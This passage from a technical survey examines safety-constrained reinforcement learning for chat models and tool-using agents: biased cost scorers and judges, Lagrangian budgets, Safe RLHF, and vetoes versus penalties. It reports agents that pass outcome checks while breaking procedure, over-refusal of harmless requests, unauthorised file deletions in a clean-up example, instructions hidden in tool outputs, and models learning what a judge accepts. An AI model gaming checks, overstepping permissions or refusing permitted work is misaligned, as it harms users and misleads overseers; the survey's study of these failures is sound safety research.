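A program can compare the folder before and after a run and report every missing file. This check takes little compute and gives the same answer every time. But the folder's final state is often the same whether or not the agent asked for confirmation, and it doesn't show whether a file was copied outside the folder.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined three models on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that checks outcomes such as the final database state. Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs broke a rule about procedure or misinformed the user. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score on a later version of the benchmark contained a procedural violation. These figures overstate the danger, since one common violation was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message.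 Cao and colleagues also used GPT-5 to find most violations, so the 27% to 78% range depends on GPT-5's accuracy.

Checking the log of tool calls catches more unsafe behaviour than checking only the final state. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* uses programs to check the log for violations that can be verified from arguments, results or changes of state, and a language-model judge for violations that depend on how the request is interpreted. Automatic checks and judges can disagree. In one group of scenarios in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), the rate of calls to tools listed as dangerous was usually higher than the rate of trajectories that judges marked unsafe. Some of the behaviour that the judges marked unsafe may also have involved no call to a listed tool.

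Judges' accuracy depends heavily on what the trainer shows them. Ghafouri (2026, *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*) created 416 faulty trajectories by inserting errors into correct ones from medical-records agents, then compared six judges' verdicts on each faulty version with their verdicts on the original. This comparison distinguishes judges that recognise errors from those that flag more actions overall. Showing judges the records system's responses improved their discrimination by 0.39, to a score of 0.75 with the full trajectory. Adding the agent's own reasoning did not help overall, and it reduced detection of misreported clinical values by 0.18.

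The rubric can also lose violations that the judge has noticed. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a deployed food-ordering agent whose automatic gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which a human reviewer confirmed 23 defects. In a larger set, the judge's notes described problems with order confirmation or the cart in 114 conversations. The rubric had no category for these problems, so 113 of the conversations ended up under "brand voice", and the gate didn't use the rubric's scores. A trainer who used that gate as a cost would have measured no unsafe behaviour in the 100 reviewed conversations.

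### Ranking and level

Training uses the cost in two ways. The policy update compares trajectories for the same prompt, so unsafe trajectories must have higher costs than safe ones. The dual update compares the average cost with the budget, so the average must equal the true rate of unsafe behaviour.

If a scorer adds 0.02 to the cost of every trajectory, the group's average cost also rises by 0.02, so the advantages stay the same and, for a given multiplier, the policy update doesn't change. But the dual update now uses an average cost of 0.03 for an agent whose true violation rate is 0.01.

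Developers mostly test scorers on ranking. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe response scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Cubing every probability a scorer outputs leaves the AUROC unchanged but can greatly lower the average. A cost model fitted only to comparisons between responses has no definite average, which is why Safe RLHF's cost model also needs another kind of label.

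Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, works out what an error in the average does to the multiplier. Let $h$ be the true rate of the unsafe event under the current policy and $\hat h$ the average that the scorer reports. The mean bias is $b = \hat h - h$. Han writes $\varepsilon$ for the budget and, after every policy step, sets

$$\lambda \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}\big(\lambda + \eta(\hat h - \varepsilon),\; 0,\; \lambda_{\max}\big)$$

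where $\eta$ is a step size and $\lambda_{\max}$ a cap. (In practice $\hat h$ is a moving average over recent batches.) If noise is ignored, the multiplier can come to rest in only three ways:

- **Interior.** Between 0 and the cap, $\lambda$ stops moving only when $\hat h = \varepsilon$. Substituting $\hat h = h + b$ gives $h = \varepsilon - b$.
- **Inactive.** At $\lambda = 0$ the multiplier stays put if $\hat h \le \varepsilon$, which means $h \le \varepsilon - b$. The constraint has no effect on training.
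- **Saturated.** At $\lambda = \lambda_{\max}$ it stays put if $\hat h \ge \varepsilon$, which means $h \ge \varepsilon - b$. The cap then determines how safe the policy becomes.

The scorer's bias shifts the budget from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon - b$. If $\varepsilon - b$ is below any rate the policy can reach, the multiplier rises to its cap, or indefinitely if it has no cap. When Roy and colleagues required a simulated character never to touch the ground, which was impossible, the multiplier grew until training collapsed. Han's result describes where the multiplier can settle but doesn't show that it gets there, and $b$ may change as the policy changes.

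### A vision-language model with two budgets

Han tested this on Qwen3-VL-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. The training prompts included harmful requests and harmless requests that look risky. The budgets were 10% for helping with harmful requests and 10% for refusing harmless ones, each with its own multiplier.

The scorer was an open 4-billion-parameter language model used without further training. For each response, Han asked it yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response declines the request, and took the probability of "yes" as the cost. The scorer ranked harmful responses well, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. But on harmless requests its average refusal probability was 0.18, while the labelled refusal rate was 0.02, a bias of $+0.16$. Subtracting this bias from the refusal budget of 0.10 gives an effective budget of $-0.06$. No policy can refuse less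 than 0% of requests, so Han's analysis predicts that the refusal multiplier will keep climbing. It did, although the 80-step runs ended well before it reached the cap of 10.

Han corrects the raw scores with isotonic regression, a form of calibration. A judge labels a sample of training responses, and the regression finds the non-decreasing function of the raw score closest to those labels. Suppose five responses have raw scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and only the third and fifth are refusals. The response scored 0.5 is a refusal but the one scored 0.6 is not, so the regression pools the two and gives both the average of their labels. The calibrated scores are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Their average is 0.4, the true share of refusals, whereas the raw scores averaged 0.52. About 200 labels per question reduced the bias to around 0.01.

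Pooling also creates ties between scores, which removes information the policy update needs. Han therefore keeps the raw scores in the base reward and uses the calibrated ones only in the penalty and the dual update. The results below are averages over three training runs with different random seeds. The runs with a budget normalise reward and cost separately within each group, which by itself has a large effect.

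| | No budget | Budget, raw scorer | Budget, calibrated scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers on about 1,030 held-out adversarial prompts | 8.9% | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| Harmful answers on HADES, an unseen benchmark | 28.9% | 23.6% | 12.8% |
| Refusals of 100 held-out harmless prompts | 1.3% | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Harm multiplier at the end | none | 2.10 | 1.92 |
| Refusal multiplier at the end | none | 2.42 | 0.00 |

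The calibrated budget led to less harm than no budget in every seed. Refusals of harmless prompts rose slightly but stayed well within their budget. With the raw scorer, the refusal multiplier kept penalising refusals even though they were very rare, and Han attributes the harm budget's weak effect to this pressure.

One shortcut is to add a score's known bias to the budget. Han tried a refusal budget of 0.26 in a single run with a different form of advantage. The refusal multiplier ended at zero as intended, but harm was 9.5%, compared with 7.1% when both scores were calibrated. A fixed penalty did no better. The harm score probably explains part of the difference. Its bias over the whole run was only $-0.02$, but early in training it was $-0.24$, so the scorer was missing harm when harm was most common. The refusal bias hardly changed during training.

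### Changing the level without changing the order

To check that the level was responsible, Han distorted the probabilities from a different scorer, a commercial model called Jev, without changing their order. Raising a probability to the power 0.3 increases it (0.1 becomes 0.5), and cubing it decreases it (0.5 becomes 0.125).

| Change to Jev's probabilities | State of the harm multiplier | Value at the end (one seed) | Held-out harm (three seeds) |
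|---|---|---|---|
| Power 0.3 | Saturated | 10 | 7.1% |
| None | Interior | 1.42 | 7.5% |
| Isotonic calibration | Interior | 1.84 | 5.8% |
| Cubed | Inactive | 0 | 12.2% |

Each distortion led to the predicted state in all three seeds. With cubed probabilities, the policy was no safer than without a budget, where harm averaged 11.0%. The saturated runs reduced harm, but the arbitrary cap of 10 determined by how much.

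Han applied the distortions to both the penalty and the dual update, so they also changed the size of the penalties. The saturated result therefore reflects both a wrong level and a differently shaped penalty. The inactive result is easier to interpret because a multiplier of zero removes the penalty.

The calibrated runs may also not have settled. In one run, the labelled harm rate over the last 20 steps was 3.2%, and the calibrated estimates stayed within three percentage points of the labels. With unbiased estimates, the harm rate in the interior state should settle at 10%, so the multiplier was probably still falling. The experiment supports the claim that bias pushes the multiplier in the predicted direction better than it supports the exact value $\varepsilon - b$.

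The same judge labelled the calibration data and measured the final harm, which could make the calibrated model look safer than it is. To check this, Han fitted the map to another model's labels, which gave similar harm (6.6% against 6.1% in a matched comparison), and had a person label 200 responses, which agreed closely with the judge's labels. *Safety as a Budget* is also limited by its single author, its small policy, and its use of single text responses with no tool calls. An AI research agent supervised by Han wrote and ran the experiment code, and no one else appears to have repeated the work.

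### A 1% budget for an agent

Scorers of agent trajectories can have biases as large as those in Han's experiment. Wang and Gao tested several judges on MCPHunt, a collection of 3,615 trajectories that tests whether agents leak data between services. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compares a judge with a human annotator on 855 responses from agents with stored memories and 855 from agents without them. Their published counts give these biases:

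| Judge and data | Labelled unsafe | Judged unsafe | Mean bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, MCPHunt | 22.5% | 28.4% | +5.9 |
| GLM-5.2, MCPHunt | 20.7% | 8.1% | −12.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no memory | 9.7% | 13.3% | +3.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with memory | 20.7% | 33.6% | +12.9 |

The last two rows come from the same judge, so a bias measured on one kind of agent may not apply to another. Missing verdicts can also distort the measured violation rate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro returned valid verdicts for 78% of the safe MCPHunt trajectories but 23% of the unsafe ones. A trainer who dropped the trajectories without valid verdicts would measure a violation rate of 1.1%, when the true rate in the full collection was 22%.

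For a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts, the bias also depends on how safe the agent already is. If the judge flags a share $s$ of unsafe trajectories and a share $f$ of safe ones, then

$$\hat h = s h + f(1-h), \qquad b = f(1-h) - (1-s)h$$

As the agent becomes safer, $h$ approaches zero and the bias approaches the false-alarm rate $f$. On MCPHunt, the judge GLM-5.2 flagged 31% of unsafe trajectories and 2.1% of safe ones. If those shares stayed fixed during training, the true violation rate could settle at about 10% under a budget of 5%. A budget of 1% would be impossible to meet, because even a perfectly safe agent would have a measured rate of 2.1%.

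If an agent has a 1% budget and its scorer overstates the violation rate by 0.02, the effective budget is $0.01 - 0.02 = -0.01$. Even if the agent stops all violations, its measured rate is still 2%, so the multiplier keeps rising. With Han's step size of 0.5, the multiplier would gain 0.005 per update and need 2,000 updates to go from 0 to 10, so a short run might show only a slow drift. Meanwhile, the penalty would push the agent away from whatever triggers false alarms, which may include useful work. If the scorer instead understates the rate by 0.02, the effective budget is 3%. The agent then settles at three times the intended violation rate while the measured rate is exactly 1%, or the constraint never activates because the agent was below 3% from the start.

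Calibration as good as Han's would not be enough here. A remaining bias of 0.01 is as large as the budget, so the effective limit would be either 0% or 2%. Better calibration needs many more labels because violations are rare. If the true rate is 1%, a random sample of 200 trajectories contains two violations on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. An isotonic map fitted to a sample with no violations gives every trajectory a cost of zero, so the constraint has no effect. Estimating a 1% rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 9,900 labelled trajectories.

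Labelling more of the trajectories that the scorer flags, and reweighting the results, reduces this number if the scorer catches most violations. Solving the equation for $h$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, $h = (\hat h - f)/(s - f)$, a standard correction that needs accurate values of $s$ and $f$. *Catching One in Five* points out that it also fails when the measured rate is zero, as it was for the ordering agent. Where ownership records exist, a program that compares deletions with them is a safer source of cost for budgets this small.

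## Safe RLHF: separate reward and cost models with a learned multiplier

For chat models, the cost usually has to come from people's judgements. A program can compare a list of deleted files with ownership records, but it can't tell whether a paragraph of advice is dangerous. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, and balanced the two with a Lagrange multiplier. They believe this was the first combination of safe reinforcement learning with RLHF, though the optimiser was older. *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, describes the same idea for general agents, with PPO trained on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost and $\lambda$ changing slowly. The published tests of Safe RLHF and its direct successors use single responses from chat and vision-language models,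 with no tool calls.

### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

In ordinary RLHF, an annotator picks the better of two responses, which is awkward when the more informative one is dangerous. Dai and colleagues give the example of someone asking how to become a serial killer, where one response refuses and the other offers organised advice. The advice is more helpful and the refusal is more harmless, so to pick one, the annotator must decide how much harm to accept for the extra helpfulness.

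Dai and colleagues asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Annotators first labelled each question-answer pair "safe" only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and financial crime. They then compared pairs of responses to the same prompt, once on each criterion. Separating the judgements made annotators somewhat more consistent. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

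### How the cost model gets a zero

The reward model uses the standard comparison loss, $-\log \sigma(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the more helpful response. As in ordinary RLHF, adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change this loss. Such a shift doesn't matter for a reward, but it could change whether a cost is within its budget.

The cost model's loss therefore has two extra terms. Here $y_w$ is the more harmful response, and $s$ is $+1$ for a response labelled unsafe and $-1$ for one labelled safe:

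$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_w) - C(x,y_l)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_w C(x,y_w)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_l C(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose both responses are safe and the model gives them costs of $-1$ and $-3$. The comparison term contributes 0.13 to the loss and the sign terms contribute 0.36. Adding 4 to both costs leaves the comparison term at 0.13 but raises the sign terms to 4.36, because both safe responses now have positive costs, which classify them as unsafe. Dai and colleagues interpret the sign terms as comparisons with an imaginary response of zero cost, on the boundary between safe and unsafe, which should rank as less harmful than any unsafe response and more harmful than any safe one.

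In the conference version of the paper, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained a cost model without the sign terms. It ranked 69.5% of pairs correctly but matched only 55.4% of the safety labels, which is little better than guessing because about half of the responses in that round were unsafe. With the sign terms, the model ranked 74.5% of pairs correctly and matched 95.6% of the labels.

The comparison term also helps. When Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model with the raw output of a safety classifier, training improved harmlessness much less. One plausible reason is that a classifier isn't directly trained to score a mildly harmful response below a very harmful one, while the comparison term trains the cost model to do this.

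### A constraint on an average score

Dai and colleagues start from the requirement that $C(x,y) \le 0$ for every prompt and every response the model might give. Since reinforcement learning can't easily enforce this, they replace it with a constraint on the average:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

The budget is $-d$. They set it to 0 in the first round of training and to $-3$ in the next two.

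The budget limits the average cost score, not the fraction of responses that are harmful. Because the cost model's scores have no upper or lower limit, very safe responses can offset harmful ones. If nine responses score $-2$ and one scores $+10$, the average is $-0.8$, so the policy meets a budget of 0 even though a tenth of its responses are harmful. Lowering the budget to $-3$ adds a margin, but how much this reduces harmful responses depends on how the scores are distributed. Since scores have no lower limit, training also keeps rewarding a response for moving from $-3$ to $-6$ while $\lambda$ is above zero, although annotators would call both safe.

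### The training loop

Each step of the PPO-Lagrangian loop samples responses, scores them with both models, updates the policy, and then updates the multiplier.

The reward and cost models score a complete response, so Dai and colleagues assign $R$ and $C$ to its final token and zero to every earlier token. They estimate separate advantages for reward and cost. A public copy of a training script from PKU-Alignment, the team behind the method, uses two critics for this, one initialised from the reward model and the other from the cost model.

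**Division by $1+\lambda$.** The policy update uses the advantage

$$A_t = \frac{A^R_t - \lambda A^C_t}{1+\lambda}$$

Dividing by $1+\lambda$ gives reward a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and cost a weight of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which add up to 1. At $\lambda = 1$ each has half the weight, and at $\lambda = 9$ cost has 90%. Without the division, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 9 would also make the whole update several times larger, much like raising the learning rate during training.

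**A KL penalty split in two.** The division would cause a problem if the KL penalty were only in the reward, because its weight would shrink to $\beta/(1+\lambda)$ just as the cost was pulling hardest on the policy. Dai and colleagues subtract half the penalty from the reward and add the other half to the cost. For a single token, the combined signal is

$$\frac{\hat r_t - \lambda \hat c_t}{1+\lambda} = \frac{r_t - \lambda c_t}{1+\lambda} - \frac{\beta}{2} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid h_t)}$$

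so the penalty's weight is $\beta/2$ whatever the multiplier does.

The average cost of one small batch is noisy and would make the multiplier fluctuate, so Dai and colleagues update it using a moving average of the cost model's outputs. The PKU-Alignment script averages over the last 128 responses.

**An update on the logarithm of $\lambda$.** Writing $J_C$ for the average cost plus $d$, the dual update is

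$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C$$

Updating the logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive without clipping. The extra factor of $\lambda_k$ comes from differentiating $\lambda J_C$ with respect to $\ln \lambda$, and it makes the multiplier's rate of change depend heavily on its current value. If $\alpha = 0.04$, as in the last two rounds, and the average cost stays 2 above the budget, the multiplier needs about 110 updates to rise from 0.1 to 1, but only 11 more to pass 5. A multiplier that shrank during a safe period is therefore slow to respond when harm returns, while a large one can grow out of control. The PKU-Alignment script caps the multiplier at 5.

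Dai and colleagues also add a supervised loss on the original instruction data, outside the division by $1+\lambda$, to preserve the model's general abilities.

The published loss seems to contain a mistake. It applies PPO's clipping to the reward and cost terms separately, then subtracts the cost term from the reward term. PPO's minimum limits updates when training maximizes the clipped term, but here training minimizes the cost term. Taken literally, the formula doesn't limit how far the probability of a token with a positive cost advantage can fall in one batch of updates. Combining the advantages first, as in the formula for $A_t$, and then clipping avoids this.

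### A side effect of dividing by $1+\lambda$

Fixing the KL weight at $\beta/2$ changes the optimization problem, because the pull towards the reference model then grows with the multiplier $\lambda$. Multiplying the combined objective by $1+\lambda$ recovers $R - \lambda C$, but with a KL weight of $\beta(1+\lambda)/2$.

The agent with a risky and a careful strategy shows the effect. With $\beta = 0.05$ and an ordinary KL penalty, a multiplier of 2.69 kept its violation rate at 2%. With Safe RLHF's version the condition becomes

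$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \exp\!\left(\frac{0.2 - 0.1\lambda}{(1+\lambda)\,\beta/2}\right)$$

and the required multiplier is about 3.59. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the exponent approaches $-4$, and the violation rate approaches 0.18%. No multiplier can push it any lower, so a budget of 0.1% would be impossible to meet, whereas the ordinary penalty allows any budget above zero. The floor is lower when $\beta$ is small or when the reference model is already safe. A trainer whose multiplier keeps rising while the violation rate stays flat should check for this as well as for a biased scorer.

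### Three rounds on a 7-billion-parameter model

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, partly because it gave both harmful and harmless responses. They repeated the full process three times, collecting new labels and training new reward and cost models each time. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also red-teamed the current model and added prompts that exposed its weaknesses.

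| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 5,318 | 4,893 | 5,550 |
| Prompts from red-teaming | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Unsafe share of responses in labelled pairs | 51% | 30% | 11% |
| Budget for average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Cost model's ranking accuracy | 74.5% | 76.1% | 74.2% |
| Cost model's accuracy on safety labels | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

The cost model became less accurate at telling safe responses from unsafe ones as the policy improved. With the third round's mix of responses, labeling every response safe would be correct 89% of the time, so the cost model's 85.9% accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test set was safe.

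Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses on the evaluation prompts to be harmful, compared with 2.45% for the final model, Beaver-v3. In pairwise comparisons by human judges, Beaver-v3's Elo rating was 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, people would therefore prefer Beaver-v3 about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

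These are large improvements over a weak starting point, but they don't show how much the multiplier contributed, since every round also added new labels and prompts. Two smaller comparisons are more informative. In one, Dai and colleagues collected single overall preferences for the first round's responses and used them for ordinary PPO. The resulting model was much more helpful than Alpaca-7B, but harmlessness improved far less than it did with Safe RLHF.

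The other comparison used a fixed penalty, $R - \nu C$, instead of the learned multiplier, at seven values of $\nu$. GPT-4 compared each trained model's responses with Alpaca-7B's. At 0.01 and 0.5, training favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and at 5, 10 and 100 it did the reverse. Values of 1 and 2 gave more balanced models, but Safe RLHF still did better.

This supports adjusting the weight during training, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. With a KL penalty, a fixed weight can have the same optimum as a learned multiplier, so Dai and colleagues may not have tried the best fixed value, such as 3. Changing the weight during a run may also help in itself, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. The fixed-weight formula also doesn't divide by $1+\nu$. If the KL coefficient stayed the same, the cost term would have overwhelmed the KL penalty at $\nu =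 100$, which may have caused some of the damage at high weights.

### What later work kept and changed

In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) kept the separate labels and made the dataset much larger. It has 166,800 preference comparisons and 265,000 question-answer pairs with safety labels, which cover 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. They trained three Alpaca models on it, using ordinary RLHF with single preferences and Safe RLHF with separate ones. The table gives the share of comparisons that each trained model won against its starting model.

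| Starting model | Helpfulness, single | Helpfulness, separate | Harmlessness, single | Harmlessness, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate labels did better in every case, though the harmlessness gain for Alpaca1 is tiny. The labels and the algorithm changed together, so the multiplier may explain only part of the gains. Ji, Hong and colleagues also asked people to grade the safety of responses and found that a cost of zero fell between the highest unsafe grade and the lowest safe one. This is good evidence that the sign terms put the boundary in the right place, but not that the average cost is accurate. The severity grades went into a separate moderation model, while the cost model's sign terms still treat minor and severe harm alike.

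*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to models that read images as well as text. It kept the separate reward and cost models, the division by $1+\lambda$ and the KL term in both signals. It also weighted the cost model's sign terms, and it capped the multiplier after uncapped updates led models to collapse.

The results suggest that harm is harder to learn than helpfulness. With 5,000 comparisons, the reward model ranked 82.2% of pairs correctly and the cost model only 54.5%. With 30,000, the figures were 86.3% and 80.4%. A trainer who splits a small labelling budget equally between the two could therefore end up with a good reward model and a nearly useless cost model.

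In one run, the multiplier rose quickly to its cap and stayed there while unsafe responses became rarer. It then oscillated while the average cost stayed near the budget, and finally fell to zero. Ji, Chen and colleagues also compared fixed and learned multipliers on Qwen2-VL-7B. With a fixed multiplier, the results depended strongly on its value, and extreme values produced gibberish. With a learned multiplier, for every starting value they tried, the final model won about 70% of comparisons on both helpfulness and safety.

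On the Safe RLHF-V paper's own test set, with GPT-4o as the judge, LLaVA-1.5-7B trained with the method beat the original model in 57.9% of comparisons on safety and 77.0% on helpfulness. PPO trained only on the safety preferences won 95.7% on safety. Optimising under a budget gives up safety beyond the required level, so this gap is not a failure in itself, but it makes the choice of budget and the accuracy of the cost model more important.

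Among other successors to Safe RLHF, CS-RLHF replaces the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty. Other variants apply the cost limit to each prompt, require it to hold with high confidence, or train offline on stored responses.

### Assumptions that fail for an agent

Dai and colleagues list their restriction to single-turn conversation as a limitation. Their reward and cost models were trained on texts of at most 512 tokens, which a single directory listing can exceed. Length also affects which actions are penalised. PPO normally uses generalised advantage estimation, which mixes later scores with the critic's predictions. At a common setting, the direct influence of the final score shrinks by 5% for each token back from the end, leaving 0.6% after 100 tokens. Earlier actions are therefore penalised mostly through the critic's predictions. If the cost critic's prediction rises as soon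 as the agent deletes a colleague's dataset, most of the penalty falls on that command. Otherwise, it falls mainly on the agent's closing message.

Assigning the cost at the end works for a chat response, but an agent's harmful action, such as a deletion, happens at a particular step, and a trainer with a log of tool calls can assign the cost to that step. Some costs are also unknown when the trajectory ends. For example, an email to the wrong person may cause harm a week later, after the policy update.

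The most serious problem is that the cost model learned from text rather than actions. None of its 14 categories covers deleting a file without permission. The right label for a deletion also depends on who owns the files, which the command doesn't show. Retraining on labelled trajectories could help, but Dai and colleagues used more than 30,000 labelled pairs in each round. An annotator also takes much longer to check forty tool calls than to read two paragraphs.

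## Vetoes, additive penalties and constraints compared

Safe RLHF combines reward and cost with a multiplier that changes during training. Trainers can also keep the weight on cost fixed or do without one. If each trajectory has a task reward $R$ and a cost $C$ of 0 or 1, the main options are:

- **Veto.** The score is $R(1-C)$, so a violation cancels the task reward.
- **Fixed penalty.** The score is $R - \lambda C$, with $\lambda$ chosen before training.
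- **Constraint.** The score is again $R - \lambda C$, but the dual update adjusts $\lambda$ during training.

A gate is a variant of the veto that rewards helpfulness only if the trajectory is safe. Every unsafe trajectory gets the same score, $-u$, whether or not it completes the task. Under a fixed penalty, an unsafe trajectory that completes the task keeps its task reward, so it scores one point more than an unsafe trajectory that fails.

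Gates can also use graded safety scores. In *SafeCtrl-RL*, Orme, Yu and Tan (2026) train a controller to rewrite a chatbot's system prompt without changing the chatbot's weights. The controller's reward is $q^6 s^4$, where $q$ is response quality and $s$ is safety, both between 0 and 1. The reward drops to zero if any critical safety measure is below a threshold, such as 0.8. Orme and colleagues argue that this prevents quality from making up for harm. That is true below the threshold, but above it, higher quality can still make up for lower safety. A response with $q = 1$ and $s = 0.86$ scores 0.547, while a perfectly safe one with $q = 0.9$ scores 0.531.

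### The eight clean-up attempts under each rule

In the clean-up task, two of the eight attempts were safe successes, two were unsafe successes and four were harmless failures. Under the veto, the safe successes score 1 and everything else scores 0, for a group mean of 0.25. With a fixed penalty of $\lambda = 5$, the unsafe successes score $-4$ and the mean is $-0.75$. The table shows the scores after subtracting the group mean. (GRPO would also divide them by their standard deviation.)

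| Outcome | Attempts | Veto | Gate with $u = 1$ | $R - 5C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 1, 2 | +0.75 | +1 | +1.75 |
| Unsafe success | 3, 4 | −0.25 | −1 | −3.25 |
| Harmless failure | 5–8 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.75 |

The veto discourages deleting a colleague's dataset exactly as much as declining the task. It discourages the deletion only mildly, but it keeps the agent from learning to do nothing. The penalty of 5 discourages the deletions strongly, but it also reinforces all four harmless failures, including the attempt in which the agent declined.

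That side effect may be temporary. Once the agent stops making unauthorised deletions, a group might have two safe successes and six harmless failures. The successes then get $+0.75$ and the failures $-0.25$ under all three rules. But by then the agent may rarely complete the task safely, so most groups would contain only harmless failures and training would have nothing to reinforce.

With a constraint, the scores change during training. Suppose the budget is 2%, the multiplier starts at zero and the step size is 0.5, as in Han's experiments. With a measured violation rate of 25%, each dual update adds 0.115 to the multiplier. It passes 1 after nine updates, when the scores for these eight attempts are close to the veto's. If the violation rate stayed at 25%, the multiplier would pass 5 after 44 updates, but it should rise more slowly as violations become rarer.

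### Groups in which a veto gives no signal

Suppose all eight attempts fail to free enough space, and two of them also delete someone's files. Under the veto, all eight score zero, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the deletions. With $R - 5C$, the mean score is $-1.25$. The two destructive failures get an advantage of $-3.75$ and the six harmless ones get $+1.25$, so the update makes deletions less likely, though it provides no information about how to succeed.

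The same thing happens if some attempts succeed but all the successes are unsafe. With a 0-or-1 task reward, the veto gives a signal only when a group contains at least one safe success. If 5% of an agent's attempts are safe successes, 66% of groups of eight will contain none. At a 25% rate, only 10% of groups will contain none. A veto therefore works better on an agent that can already do the task safely fairly often, perhaps after supervised training on good examples. Partial credit for the task also helps because safe failures can then receive different scores, but unsafe trajectories all still score zero.

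Long trajectories make this worse. If an agent breaks a rule on the third of forty tool calls, a veto sets its score to zero whatever it does in the remaining 37. The score then gives it no incentive to finish the task, restore the file or tell the user. A fixed penalty still rewards finishing the task, but neither method rewards repairing the damage unless the reward or cost measures it.

### Agents trained with gates, vetoes and penalties

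Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) used a gate in *SafeSearch* to train an agent that can only search and answer questions, so unsafe behaviour here means harmful queries and answers rather than harmful changes to an environment. They found that access to search made models more dangerous, and that training for accuracy made this worse. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, a 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful responses 14.3% of the time without search, 27.3% as an untrained search agent, and 36.3% after training for accuracy.

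Their remedy mixes ordinary questions with harmful requests. On ordinary questions, the agent earns a reward for an exactly correct answer, with no safety term. On harmful requests, a language-model judge labels the response, which scores $-1.5$ if it is unsafe and between 1 and 4 if it is safe. More helpful safe responses score higher, such as those that explain the relevant law instead of simply refusing. A small additive term gives $+1$ for each safe search query and $-3.5$ for each unsafe one, both multiplied by 0.01.

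The next table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model, trained with PPO, on 919 other harmful requests. Helpfulness is the average score, from 1 to 4, of the safe responses.

| Training reward | Harmful responses | Helpfulness | Responses that used search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 32.4% | 2.55 | 72.8% |
| Full SafeSearch reward | 2.2% | 2.69 | 21.8% |
| Without the query term | 8.9% | 2.42 | 41.9% |
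| Same score for every safe response | 2.6% | 1.81 | 31.9% |
| Without either | 3.0% | 1.84 | 15.3% |

Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed. A gate that rewarded every safe response equally was about as safe as the full version, but its safe responses were much less helpful. So the graded scores mostly discouraged bare refusals, which a simple safety label would have given full reward. The query term had a surprisingly large effect, given that it contributed at most 0.035 per query. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to the agent learning to search safely instead of avoiding search.

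The method worked less well on a 3-billion-parameter model, which still gave harmful responses to 48.9% of a set of adversarial prompts, compared with 1.9% for the larger model. The same judge scored responses in training and in the final test, so some of the improvement may come from the models learning what that judge accepts.

Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to a pure veto. They trained agents in a sandbox with simulated tools and labelled each situation by the threat it posed. For a benign request, the agent had to make a well-formed tool call without asking for confirmation. For a malicious one, it had to refuse and make no call. For a sensitive request or a manipulative tool output, it had to ask the user and act only if the answer was yes. The simulated user answered yes or no at random. Each rule gave a score of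 1 or 0, which was multiplied by format checks on the output, so breaking any condition reduced the whole reward to zero.

In the researchers' own tests, a 14-billion-parameter agent's score for handling malicious requests rose from 5.6 to 99.2 out of 100, and its score for sensitive ones rose from 0 to 86.2. InjecAgent, a public benchmark, tests whether instructions hidden in tool outputs can take over an agent. The attack score on this benchmark fell from 12.4 to 3.0. But a version trained only on threats from users scored 51.4, much worse than the original model, so learning to refuse bad requests didn't teach the agent to distrust tool outputs.

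After Sha and colleagues' training, the 14-billion-parameter agent's accuracy on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard fell from 95.5% to 67.3%, although scores on their own utility test rose and they conclude that the training preserves usefulness. The veto may not have caused the drop. As they describe it, the reward for a benign request checks that a tool call has a name and validly formatted arguments, but not that the tool or arguments are right, so an agent could earn the full reward for a useless call.

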